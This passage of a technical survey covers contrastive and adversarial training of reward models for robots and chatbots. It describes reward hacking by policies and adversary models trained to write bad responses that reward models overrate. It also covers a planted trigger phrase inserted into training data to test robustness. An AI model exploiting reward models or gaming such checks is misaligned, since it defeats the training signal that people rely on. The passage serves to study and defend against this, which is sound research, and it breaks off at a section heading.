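In CounterAlign, Kondoh and colleagues train their reward model on instructions mined from the dataset within a set range of similarity, rather than on generated text. They object that relabelling with large models is expensive and inherits those models' weaknesses in spatial reasoning.

Their measure of similarity ignores the words. For a moment in one demonstration, they search all the recordings made under another instruction for the closest match:

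similarity = largest value of (similarity of images × similarity of movements)

The movement term multiplies the cosines of successive pairs of actions, so small differences compound. Ten pairs with a cosine of 0.97 each give a product of only 0.74.

The robot data includes the instructions "pick up the light blue spoon from the grey bowl" and "pick up the pink fork from the grey bowl". Suppose the images have a similarity of 0.95 and the movements 0.80, and the method accepts products from 0.5 to 0.9. The product is 0.76, so the fork instruction becomes a negative for the spoon video. But if the fork lies right beside the spoon, the movements might have a similarity of 0.97, which raises the product to 0.92, and the method leaves the instruction out as too similar. The rule protects against false negatives, but it could also exclude instructions that name the wrong object when the robot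 is most likely to confuse the two, much as semi-hard selection excluded the hardest negatives in face recognition.

CounterAlign also replaces actions, either alone or together with the instruction, and treats the pairs with both replaced as unlabelled. A second reward model learns to separate expert actions from the policy's own, as in GAIL. The total reward is

r = (1 − w) · log D_adv + w · log D_rel

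where D_adv is the probability that the action came from an expert, D_rel is the probability that instruction and action belong together, and w sets the balance.

Kondoh and colleagues found that D_rel tended to memorise its training data and give outputs close to 0 or 1. Such outputs make a poor reward. Two expert actions with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 earn almost exactly the same, so the policy can't learn which is better. They therefore added a term that rewards uncertainty, measured by the entropy

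H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is 0.69 at p = 0.5 but only 0.06 at p = 0.99.

They tested each component on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated robot tasks. The table shows success rates averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks, with 100 trials in each. In the first column the objects have moved since training, and in the second the robot has to perform a changed task. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

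| Method | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| copying the expert | 26.8% | 24.8% |
| reinforcement learning with D_adv only | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| + D_rel with changed instructions and actions | 38.8% | 31.8% |
| + entropy term | 41.0% | 35.8% |
| + unlabelled pairs | 37.5% | 40.5% |
| + changed instructions for the critic | 40.8% | 41.0% |
| + changed data for the policy | 40.5% | 36.3% |

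The complete CounterAlign method changes the instructions for the critic but not the data for the policy. The critic is the network that estimates how much reward will follow from an action.

When objects moved, the biggest improvement came from reinforcement learning with D_adv, before any relabelling. Adding only mismatched instructions and actions to this made almost no difference. Adding the entropy term, the unlabelled pairs and the change to the critic as well raised success on changed tasks to 9.8 points above D_adv alone. Each figure comes from 400 trials, so a gap of less than about 7 points could easily be chance, and most of the single steps are too small to interpret.

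The gain on changed tasks is expected, because better negatives should help when the robot has to follow the instruction and can't just repeat a familiar movement. The results also suggest that how training handles doubtful pairs and overconfident scores may matter as much as the near misses. But Kondoh and colleagues didn't test the entropy term without the mismatched pairs, so it may have helped for reasons unrelated to those pairs.

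On a real two-armed robot, the average success rate on the steps of four tasks was 63% with the complete method and 48% with copying the expert. That experiment did not test the method without relabelling. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with more varied training data, the robot completed 4.03 tasks in a row on average, up from 3.93.

None of these results tests resistance to exploitation, because during training the policy only imitates recorded expert actions and never tries new ones to see what reward they earn. Training weights each expert action by exp(β · advantage), where the advantage is how much better the critic rates that action than usual. If β times the advantage is 1, the weight is 2.7, and if it is −1, the weight is 0.37. If D_rel gave a high score to some odd manoeuvre, the policy would be unlikely to discover it during this training.

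### The same relabelling for policies

*CAST* (Glossop, Chen et al., 2025) uses counterfactual instructions to train the policy directly, without a reward model. At points where a robot could have done something else, a vision-language model generates another instruction, such as turning left towards a door instead of right into a hallway. A simpler policy then generates the movement for it. The new instruction is meant to describe the new movement, so the policy being trained gets an extra correct example instead of a negative one.

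Human judges considered about 70% of the counterfactual instructions accurate. Despite the inaccurate ones, the method roughly doubled success rates on both navigation and object-handling tasks. In the object-handling tests, training on the counterfactual instructions made little difference when the scene had no distracting objects, because the image alone showed what to do. It helped when other objects made several actions plausible.

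Generated behaviour could show a reward model what success looks like under the new instruction, which false instructions don't do. However, Glossop and colleagues generate only the robot's movements, not the images it would have seen while making them. Someone would still need to record or simulate those episodes for a reward model that judges video.

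## Language reward models tested and trained on contrasting instructions

For a chatbot, the goal description is the user's prompt and the behaviour is the response. A reward model for RLHF takes both as input and returns a score. Several research teams have found reward models whose scores depend mostly on the response, a failure similar to Robometer rewarding a robot for opening the wrong drawer. They have tried to correct this with similar instructions, responses borrowed from other prompts, and prompts written to reverse which response is preferred.

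### How a reward model can ignore the prompt

Most of these models learn from pairs of responses to one prompt, where a person preferred one of the two. If x is the prompt, y₁ the preferred response and y₂ the rejected one, the usual loss, called Bradley–Terry, is

L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Suppose the prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models, which describe how inks mix. The table gives invented scores from two reward models.

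| Response | Model that uses the prompt | Model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| cyan, magenta and yellow | 2 | 2 |
| there are lots of nice colours | 0 | 0 |
| red, green and blue | 0 | 2 |

If the training pair is the first two responses, the gap is 2 and the loss is 0.13 for both models. The models differ only on "red, green and blue", the right answer to a question about additive colours. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that different prompts in a dataset usually come with different responses. A model can therefore keep lowering the loss by judging responses alone.

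InfoNCE over descriptions has the reverse weakness, because it does not constrain an offset that depends only on the behaviour. Bradley–Terry does not constrain an offset that depends only on the prompt, but this is harmless because the offset changes the scores of all responses to that prompt equally. The problem is that the Bradley–Terry loss also allows the whole reward to depend only on the response.

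Mao and colleagues tested a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on two of the datasets used to train it. They replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset and recomputed the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. The gaps stayed centred around their original values.

To measure how much of a gap has nothing to do with the prompt, they look for the number g that satisfies

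average over prompts of σ(gap under that prompt − g) = ½

The average, g, gives more weight to prompts that were likely to produce the two responses. If three equally likely prompts give gaps of 3, 2 and 1, then g is 2. For the prompt with a gap of 3, the responses alone account for 2 and the prompt for the remaining 1.

Reward models for mathematics can also select solutions almost as well without the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had a language model write 16 solutions to each problem and a reward model pick the best. Average accuracy on four tests was 64.4% without this selection, 66.5% with it, and 66.1% when the reward model was given the solutions without the question.

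That result is less alarming than it looks, because all 16 solutions were attempts at the right problem and a written solution often repeats the important numbers. The scores changed more when Xu and colleagues altered the numbers in the question than when they deleted the question, so the reward model did compare the question with the solution when it had both.

### Similar instructions with different answers

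A harder test is to give the reward model a good response to a slightly different request. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built such a test, called Contrast Instructions, from four existing datasets. They used a sentence encoder to find pairs of instructions with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, and took the response people preferred for each instruction. In one pair, one instruction is about the primary colours in subtractive colour models and the other is about those in additive models.

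Each pair supports two kinds of test. The response test fixes the instruction and checks whether the reward model scores the matching response above the other one. The instruction test fixes the response and checks whether the model scores it higher with the matching instruction than with the other one.

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's language model LLaMA-7B into a reward model for each dataset. The table shows accuracy on the response test, where guessing gives 50%. The human figures come from majority votes by three of the researchers on 100 examples.

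| Task | People | Ordinary reward model | With two cheap remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| answering questions (StackExchange) | 81.0% | 50.1% | 53.6% |
| translation (WMT) | 89.0% | 56.4% | 60.4% |
| paraphrasing tweets (Twitter) | 83.0% | 60.1% | 62.9% |
| summarising news (RealSumm) | 78.0% | 47.7% | 52.6% |

The summarising result is surprising because the articles in a pair can cover quite different subjects. In one pair, one article is about a woman left homeless by a storm and the other is about a couple who had nearly given up hope of having a child.

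On the instruction test, the ordinary models averaged 49.4% and people 81.7%. The models' low score matters less for a policy, which never has to choose between prompts. Bradley–Terry training also lets a model add any constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt, which can distort the results of the instruction test without changing which response scores highest.

The similarity range is the only automatic check that a response is wrong for the other instruction, and it lets some false negatives through. In one Twitter pair, both tweets announce that EJ Manuel was the first quarterback picked in the draft, so a paraphrase of either roughly fits both. Cases like this may partly explain why people scored well below 100%.

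The two cheap remedies don't use contrasting instructions at all. ConvexDA changes the training data:

1. Make five versions of each response by replacing words with synonyms.
2. Embed the versions and reduce each embedding to two dimensions, so that they become points on a plane.
3. Pick a point at a corner of the shape that encloses them all, and train on that version instead of the original.

The training set stays the same size, so the compute needed hardly changes. At scoring time, RewardFusion finds training examples whose similarity to the current instruction and response is above 0.95, and averages their scores with the response's own score, weighted by similarity. If a response scores 1.0 and two neighbours with a similarity of 0.96 score 0.4 and 0.6, the result is 0.67. This smooths out erratic scores, but it could also blur a distinction that depends on one word if the sentence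 encoder places both versions close together.

Together the remedies raised average accuracy on the response test from 53.6% to 57.3%, with ConvexDA contributing more. Fine-tuning directly on pairs of similar instructions raised accuracy to 64.2% on the response test and from 49.4% to 62.9% on the instruction test. Shen and colleagues call that comparison unfair because the training and test examples had the same format. The tuned models still scored almost 20 points below people.

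Accuracy on the datasets' ordinary test pairs rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%, so testing on those pairs alone would not have revealed the original weakness or most of the improvement.

### Responses borrowed from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) starts from a causal argument. A person's preference may depend on how well a response meets the request, or on features unrelated to the request, such as length and bold type. If 80% of preferred responses are longer, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by picking the longer response. When good answers also tend to be long, the data can't show whether people were responding to quality or length.

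Their remedy is to show the same response under other prompts. For each training example they draw two others at random, which gives four borrowed responses. They then label new pairs by two rules:

- A response written for the prompt beats a borrowed one, even if people had rejected it in the original pair. This gives eight new pairs.
- Two borrowed responses tie. This gives six more.

A long answer with bold headings now wins under its own prompt and loses or ties under others, so its style no longer predicts the label. Liu and colleagues prove that preferences in the new data don't depend on such features. However, the training set still includes the original 700,000 pairs and whatever biases they have.

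Most of the new pairs are too easy to be useful, so Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model, ran it on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. For example, they kept a pair of irrelevant answers if the model gave the longer one a 0.8 probability of winning, because the correct probability for a tie is 0.5. About a third of the pairs passed. This is the selection step of the proposed loop, but they ran it only once and on existing responses.

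Accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known winners, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Mao and colleagues later repeated the method with Llama 3 and Mistral models. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also repeated it, with two sizes of Gemma, in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They had to adapt the loss because ordinary Bradley–Terry training does not allow for ties.

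| Reward model | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, original study | 51.5% → 65.6% | 78.5% → 83.9% | 94.6% → 90.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50% → 56% | 67% → 75% | 78% → 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% → 52% | 60% → 65% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 9B, adapted loss | 63.4% → 68.0% | 89.7% → 81.0% | 82.9% → 91.4% |
| Gemma 2B, adapted loss | 54.8% → 57.2% | 83.2% → 68.9% | 66.2% → 79.5% |

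Scores on difficult chat improved every time, but safety scores fell sharply in both runs with the adapted loss. The labelling rule may be partly responsible. If a prompt asks how to break into a house, the rule ranks a response that explains how above a harmless answer to some other question, even when people rejected the explanation.

A reward model can learn to reject borrowed responses by their topic alone, as with the randomly swapped instructions used for agents and robots. It may learn to favour on-topic responses and give less weight to style, but still confuse additive with subtractive colours.

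Lu and colleagues' own method measures how well a response matches its prompt. They trained a small network to predict the prompt's embedding from the response, and call the squared error s. With s₁ for the preferred response and s₂ for the rejected one, the loss becomes

L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) + k · (s₁ − s₂))

If the preferred response also matches the prompt better, k · (s₁ − s₂) might be −0.5. The reward gap then has to be 0.5 larger to reach the same loss, so that pair has a stronger effect on training.

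This raised the 9-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%, slightly above the 85.9% for their version of RRM. They also wrote two longer versions of good responses, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted off it. Their reward model scored the on-topic version higher 64.2% of the time. The ordinary reward model did so only 50.0% of the time, so standard training on a fairly recent model still produced a reward model that couldn't detect mild drift.

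Safety accuracy also fell slightly with this method, from 89.7% to 88.2%. Lu and colleagues explain that a good response to a harmful request should not do what the prompt asks. A robot told to open the middle drawer should open it, but a chatbot's reward model can't score responses only on how closely they match the prompt.

### Prompts written to reverse a preference

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write two responses to a prompt, along with two criteria that lead to opposite preferences between them. This is the nearest equivalent to generated contrasting descriptions. In one example, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Under one criterion, the better essay gives nutritional and historical facts, and under the other, the better essay covers the effect on the food industry.

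Every pair of responses appears twice with opposite labels, so a reward model that ignores the criterion gets exactly half of the labels right. A second version of the data replaces each criterion with a short scenario, such as a student preparing for a business competition. In a blind check of 100 examples, people agreed with the labels 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral reward model on this data mixed with ordinary preferences.

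| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| criteria | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| scenarios | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Multifaceted Bench | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| RewardBench, no added criterion | 81.8% | 83.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the training data and the first two tests, so the 10.8-point gain on Multifaceted Bench, which another team built, is better evidence than the results on those tests. The RewardBench result suggests that learning to follow criteria did not reduce general accuracy.

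The untuned model's 86.7% is also far above the near-chance results on Contrast Instructions. Pitis and colleagues deliberately made their examples easy to judge. A criterion also states which feature to look for, whereas the reward model needs to know some colour theory to judge answers to a question about subtractive colours.

The models still gave too little weight to instructions that conflicted with how they usually scored responses. Pitis and colleagues added a criterion that asked for bad responses and applied it to 1,000 conversations that people had judged. Without the criterion, the tuned model agreed with people 77% of the time, so a complete reversal would have lowered agreement to 23%. With the criterion, the tuned model's agreement fell only to 52%, while GPT-4 Turbo's was 39%.

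Contrasting prompts made a reward model worse in an experiment by Mao and colleagues. They took half of a preference dataset and added a copy of each example with the labels reversed. To justify the reversal, they added a sentence to the prompt asking for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever favored the originally rejected one.

A one-billion-parameter model trained on the original data averaged 52.0% on RewardBench, and adding the reversed examples lowered this to 46.4%. The added examples all followed a simple rule about length, which made them easier to learn than the originals. The model began to score the originally rejected responses higher even without the extra sentence.

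Both figures are close to chance, so this was a weak model. The data had the same symmetry that worked for Pitis and colleagues, but the results probably differed because of the size of the model and the variety of the prompts. Two fixed sentences do far less to train a model to attend to the wording than thousands of different criteria. Captions with an inserted "not" failed for a similar reason.

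Mao and colleagues recovered most of the loss, reaching 51.6%, by training first on pairs with a small prompt-free gap g and postponing pairs that the model could already separate without the prompt. On ordinary data, this ordering raised a Llama 3 model's RewardBench average from 72% to 82% without any new examples, compared with 77% for RRM.

Later projects state the goal as a general principle. *RewardAnything* (2025) trains reward models to score responses against any principle stated in words. *RLBFF* (2025) uses yes-or-no principles, some of them negated, such as "avoidance of repetition". Its benchmark keeps only labels on which all three annotators agreed. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a language model improve or damage one quality of an answer at a time. It also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties, as RRM does.

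### Goals taken from the response

Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, add a contrastive loss to Bradley–Terry training, but their goals are not sentences. A language model computes an internal list of numbers, called a hidden state, at every word or part of a word. Nath and colleagues use a later state of a good response as the goal for an earlier one:

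L = L_BT − λ · [log σ(cos(h, h⁺)) + log(1 − σ(cos(h′, h⁻)))]

L_BT is the Bradley–Terry loss, and λ sets the balance between the loss terms. The states h and h′ come from random points in the preferred response, h⁺ from a later point in that response, and h⁻ from any point in the rejected one. In math problems, this pulls the states from early steps of a correct solution towards those from its later steps and away from those of a wrong solution.

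The negatives are therefore parts of worse responses to the same prompt. The contrast is between behaviours, and the added loss does not directly penalise a model that ignores the prompt.

AUROC for telling correct from incorrect solutions rose by about 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.09 on MATH, the two benchmarks whose training problems the reward model had seen. It rose by an average of 0.04 on five other benchmarks. Accuracy on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations rose from 68.2% to 70.5%.

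### Policies trained or selected with these rewards

Researchers have used these reward models in three ways. Best-of-N generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger N makes it more likely that the chosen response is one the reward model overrates. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy to favour responses the reward model ranked best over those it ranked worst. In PPO, a full reinforcement learning method, the policy keeps generating new responses and receiving scores for them.

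The adjusted win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which a language-model judge prefers the response to GPT-4's, corrected for length. The experiments use different starting policies, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Change to the reward model | Use | Measure | Ordinary | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| similar instructions | PPO | usefulness, rated by people | 50.9% | 57.8% |
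| borrowed responses | best of 8 | adjusted win rate | 36.9% | 47.7% |
| borrowed responses | best of 64 | adjusted win rate | 40.5% | 62.8% |
| borrowed responses | DPO | adjusted win rate | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| small prompt-free gaps first | DPO | adjusted win rate | 30.5% | 40.6% |
| match with the prompt | best of 8 | adjusted win rate | 48.3% | 49.9% |
| goals from the response | PPO | accuracy on GSM8K | 79.3% | 80.5% |

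Shen and colleagues trained their policies on StackExchange questions, using the reward model tuned on similar instructions. They didn't report policies for ConvexDA or RewardFusion. Usefulness improved, and so did the score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. That score rose from 3.44 to 3.89 for single questions and from 2.39 to 3.18 for longer conversations. Factual accuracy barely changed.

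Relevance was 92.4% for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and 92.2% for the one trained with the tuned model. The ordinary reward model failed to distinguish which of two similar questions a response answered, but the policy trained on it rarely went off topic. That policy started from a model that already answered the question asked, and training penalised drift from that model. A reward model's insensitivity to the prompt need not lead to exploitation if training gives the policy little incentive to go off topic.

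Much of RRM's improvement came from shorter responses. With DPO, the average length fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters, and the win rate without length correction rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%. Liu and colleagues also tested ODIN, a reward model that separates length from quality but does not correct for other artefacts. Its policy reached a length-corrected win rate of 48.3% and scored slightly higher than RRM's on MT-Bench (8.39 against 8.31). Leaving out the ties made little difference.

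The best-of-N results are stronger evidence that RRM resists exploitation. Going from 8 to 64 candidates raised the length-adjusted win rate by 3.7 points with the ordinary reward model and by 15.1 points with RRM. Without the length adjustment, RRM still led at 64 candidates, 63.0% to 57.6%. Bukharin and colleagues, who study adversarial training of reward models, also found RRM effective.

Liu and colleagues also planted a weakness by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. They then added the same phrase to some of the candidates in a best-of-N test. RRM picked candidates with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did. Unlike the win rates, this test isolates one known trick, but the researchers inserted it, so no policy had to discover it.

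More accurate reward models did not always lead to much better responses. Lu and colleagues' method gained 3.6 points on RewardBench, but only 1.6 on the adjusted win rate and nothing on the unadjusted one. Mao and colleagues' method beat RRM by five points on RewardBench with Llama 3, but by only 1.1 points on the adjusted win rate in a separate experiment with DPO policies.

Nath and colleagues could check their policies against correct answers, so they didn't need a judge that may share the reward model's biases. After PPO with the ordinary reward model, the policy was slightly less accurate than before on four of seven mathematics benchmarks. When they added the contrastive loss to the reward model's training, the policy improved on all seven and scored on average 1.7 points higher than the one trained with the ordinary reward model. They suspect the gain was small because another language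 model had written all the solutions in the reward model's training data, and they suggest retraining the reward model on the policy's own solutions.

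## Adversarial training of reward models in RLHF, and how it compares

Retraining a reward model on the policy's own responses corrects mistakes only after the policy has found them. Adversarial training looks for mistakes in advance by training a separate language model, the adversary, to write bad responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model then trains on those responses as examples of what to reject. This method keeps the prompt fixed and changes the response, whereas writing contrasting goal descriptions keeps the recorded episode fixed and changes the description. Researchers have trained policies on reward models hardened with adversarial responses, so there is direct evidence about whether the hardening helps.

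### How Adv-RM finds bad responses

The best-known version is Adv-RM, by Bukharin and colleagues. It uses the Bradley–Terry preference loss from the previous section, which falls as the preferred response's score rises above the rejected one's. When the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one 0, the loss is 0.13 and the gradient on each score has magnitude 0.12. When the preferred response scores 1 and the rejected one 3, the loss is 2.13 and the magnitude is 0.88, about seven times as large. A few badly misranked pairs can therefore change a reward model that already fits its ordinary training data.

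The difficulty is knowing that a response is bad without asking a person each time. Adv-RM relies on a second reward model for this. One round works as follows:

1. Train an adversary by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target reward model scores high and the second reward model scores low.
2. Keep a response only if the target scores it above the starting policy's average for that prompt, and if the two reward models disagree about it far more than they do about ordinary responses.
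3. Pair it with an ordinary response from the starting policy, choosing one that the target scored above average. Label the ordinary response as preferred and the adversary's as rejected.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new reward model and repeat.

In step 1, the adversary's reward is

- R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T
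- R₁ − C otherwise

R₁ and R₂ are the scores from the target and the second model, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. T is the starting policy's average, and C is large enough that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12. The table gives invented scores with λ = 10 and T = 0.

| Response | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − R₂ | Adversary's reward |
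|---|---|---|---|---|
| both models like it, the target much more | 5 | 1 | 4 | −5 |
| the target likes it, the second model doesn't | 1 | −2 | 3 | 21 |
| neither likes it | −1 | −3 | 2 | −1 − C |

An adversary rewarded only for disagreement would choose the first response, which may well be good. The large λ makes the second response far more attractive.

Bukharin and colleagues tested each part of this design using a larger reward model, Llama-Nemotron 70B, as a substitute for human preferences. An attack counted as successful if the target scored the response above average while the larger model scored it near the bottom of the range for ordinary responses. The complete method succeeded 93% of the time. It succeeded 73% of the time without the filter in step 2, 16% with equal weights on the two reward models, and never without the threshold T.

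### Mislabelled pairs and shared blind spots

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading public reward models and had four people compare pairs of responses without knowing which method had produced them. An attack succeeded if the judges preferred the response that the reward model had scored lower. Each method had 50 samples. The last column is for an ordinary policy trained for three times the duration that gave the best results.

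| Reward model | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B | Overtrained policy, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The weaknesses were crude, such as high scores for text that was partly nonsense, and each reward model had different ones.

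On the two Nemotron models, 17% and 21% of the attacks failed, meaning that people judged the adversary's response at least as good as the other one. Adv-RM's training has no human check, so it would still label such a response as rejected. If its training pairs had the same error rate, about 170 to 210 of the 1,000 added pairs would be mislabelled. This estimate is rough. With 50 samples, each percentage could be off by about 10 points, and the reward models that Bukharin and colleagues retrained were smaller ones that the human judges never assessed. Some of the failures may also have been ties, which do less harm than reversed labels.

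A language model could check the pairs, but the choice of model would matter a lot. Llama 405B recognised only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron as successful, compared with 83% for people, so using it as a filter would have discarded most of the useful examples.

For a response that the target scores highly, the outcome depends on whether the second reward model is right about it:

| | Second model scores it low | Second model scores it high |
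|---|---|---|
| the response is bad | added with the correct label | missed |
| the response is good | added with the wrong label | left out |

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the top right cell, where both reward models overrate the same bad response. The adversary's reward makes this problem worse because it trains the adversary to avoid weaknesses that the two models share. For example, if both models give a padded answer a score of 2, the adversary earns 2 − 20 = −18 for writing it. In the experiments with Llama-Nemotron as the stand-in, the two reward models were trained on the same Llama-Nemotron-labelled data in different orders. If the preferred responses in that data tended to be longer, both models would probably have learned to favour length.

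The errors also have to be large for disagreement between the two reward models to reveal them. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 among the adversary's responses, but only −0.05 among the starting policy's ordinary responses.

### Policies trained on the hardened reward model

Policies trained on an ordinary reward model usually improve at first, then get worse as they start exploiting it. With Adv-RM, policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many training steps. Bukharin and colleagues measured this on 128 held-out prompts, using two language models and a reward model as judges.

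In the setting with a stand-in for human preferences, Adv-RM raised the peak quality of policies only slightly above that of ordinary training. Most of the benefit was that quality declined less after the peak. A team that always stopped training at the peak would therefore gain little from Adv-RM, but finding the peak requires a reliable measure of quality. The stand-in was also one of the reward models that Adv-RM had fooled, although these policies never trained on its scores, so training did not push them to exploit it.

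RRM, which trains on responses taken from other prompts, was a strong competitor, but policies trained on it were less stable. Most of Adv-RM's advantage would not have shown up on a fixed test such as RewardBench, where accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

The human test of the overtrained policies suggests a limit to what a reward model can learn from the adversary. People judged about a fifth of these policies' attacks successful, and Bukharin and colleagues note that the policies often wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Much of what the adversary finds must therefore be behaviour that an ordinary policy rarely produces. Retraining on this behaviour still helped, perhaps by lowering the scores of unfamiliar responses in general.

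Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversary's responses are too similar to one another, so the reward model overfits to them. This resembles generator collapse, which *Adversarial Contrastive Estimation* countered with an entropy floor. Adv-RM's adversarial reward has no term that encourages variety.

Ordinary RLHF took 224 GPU-hours, with 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each adversarial round added 192 to train the adversary and 32 to retrain the reward model, so two rounds brought the total to 672. Two rounds gave the best policies. After that, the attack no longer worked, but this shows only that one kind of adversary had stopped finding weaknesses.

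### Robustness to one attack but not another

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tests whether a defence against one kind of attack also works against others. Its training method alters a response and adds a penalty if the altered version outscores the original:

penalty = max(0, r(altered) − r(original))²

If the original scores 1.0 and the altered version scores 1.5, the penalty is 0.25. If the altered version scores 0.8, there is no penalty. The alterations are typos, automatic word swaps and unrelated sentences, which hardly ever improve a response. Few examples are therefore mislabelled, and the method doesn't need a second reward model or a validity check.

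The researchers trained several versions of a small reward model and attacked each one on the same 100 prompts. In the first three attacks, a search program edited a bad response for up to 512 rounds to raise its score above a good response's. In the fourth, the program inserted an unrelated sentence into a good response, and the attack succeeded if the score went up. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

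| Training | Simple character and word edits | Word swaps chosen using the model's gradients | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| against simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| against gradient-based swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| against inserted text | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

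Training against either kind of word edit gave little protection against inserted sentences. Training against inserted text almost eliminated the weakness to inserted sentences but left the reward model vulnerable to most word edits. In search models, training against one attack sometimes made another slightly more successful. For rerankers, which reorder search results, training against inserted text raised the success rate of simple edits from 94.2% to 96.2%, and training against simple edits raised that of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%.

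The combined training, which also included small random-looking changes to the word embeddings, gave the broadest protection, but plausible word swaps still succeeded 97% of the time. Because the attack had an unusually large budget, the average number of edits it needed is more informative than its success rate. That number rose from 49 to 83. According to the paper, no method was completely robust to any attack.

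Training the reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases (hard positives) did little against any of the attacks. It may still be worth doing to keep the scores of accurate rewordings from falling, but it does not replace examples of errors.

Contrasting descriptions probably have the same transfer problem, since caption models trained on inserted negations hardly improved at rejecting added details. A generator that always makes the same kind of edit would likely harden a reward model against only that kind of edit.

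The researchers then trained 8-billion-parameter policies with the ordinary and combined reward models. A language-model judge compared the policies' responses to 1,774 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. It picked the policy trained with the combined reward model 46.3% of the time and the one trained with the ordinary reward model 42.6% of the time, with 11.1% ties. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%.

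These differences are statistically significant but small. Against the model before RLHF, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model won 55.5% of comparisons and lost 39.2%, while the policy trained on the combined reward model won 57.5% and lost 38.4%. Policies trained on the hardened models also drifted less from their starting point. This is consistent with less exploitation but doesn't measure it directly, because a reward model that gives smaller rewards for change would have the same effect.

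### Other ways to label a response as bad

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) avoids the need for a second reward model by controlling which language model writes the response. Its method, REFORM, uses one language model trained to follow human preferences and another trained on the same preferences reversed. At each word, the first model proposes several likely continuations, and REFORM picks one that the reward model scores low. The result should be a good response with a low score. With the second model, REFORM picks continuations that the reward model scores high, to get a bad response with a high score. It keeps only the responses that reverse the reward model's original ranking.

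REFORM's good responses with low scores are a useful addition because they help keep the reward model from learning to reject anything unusual. Adv-RM adds unusual responses only as examples to reject, so a reward model could learn to do this, much as caption models learned to reject true rewordings.

Pathmanathan and Huang applied REFORM to 5% of the original pairs, which enlarged the dataset by about 10%, whereas RRM made it eight times as large. To test the reward models, they lengthened responses or repeated, misspelled or capitalized harmful phrases. On average, the REFORM reward model lost less accuracy than the ordinary one or RRM, although it did slightly worse with capitals. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, which is three and nine examples out of 512. Policies trained with the REFORM reward model wrote slightly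 less harmful responses and were about as readable.

The labels can still be wrong, because a language model that follows human preferences can write something bad, especially when REFORM keeps choosing its lower-scoring words, and a model trained on reversed preferences can write something harmless.

Mathematics allows a stricter check because problems have reference answers. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model at every step of policy training. A program that compares answers with the reference selects one of the policy's correct solutions, and a language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. If the program finds that the answer is still right, the language model tries again. The reward model then trains on the pair of correct and incorrect solutions.

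The program's acceptances are much more reliable than its rejections. In a test by Hong and colleagues, 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, but it also rejected 37% of all correct solutions, usually because the answer had an unfamiliar format. It could therefore reject a rewritten solution that was still correct, and that solution would pass the check as a wrong one. The risk is probably small here, because the language model is instructed to change the answer. It would matter more for contrasting descriptions, because a check that reliably confirms true descriptions may not be reliable when it declares one false.

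Training with Cooper improved a small language model's average accuracy on mathematics tests by 0.54%. Hong and colleagues report that updating the reward model prevented the reward hacking they saw with a fixed one.

### Using information inside the reward model

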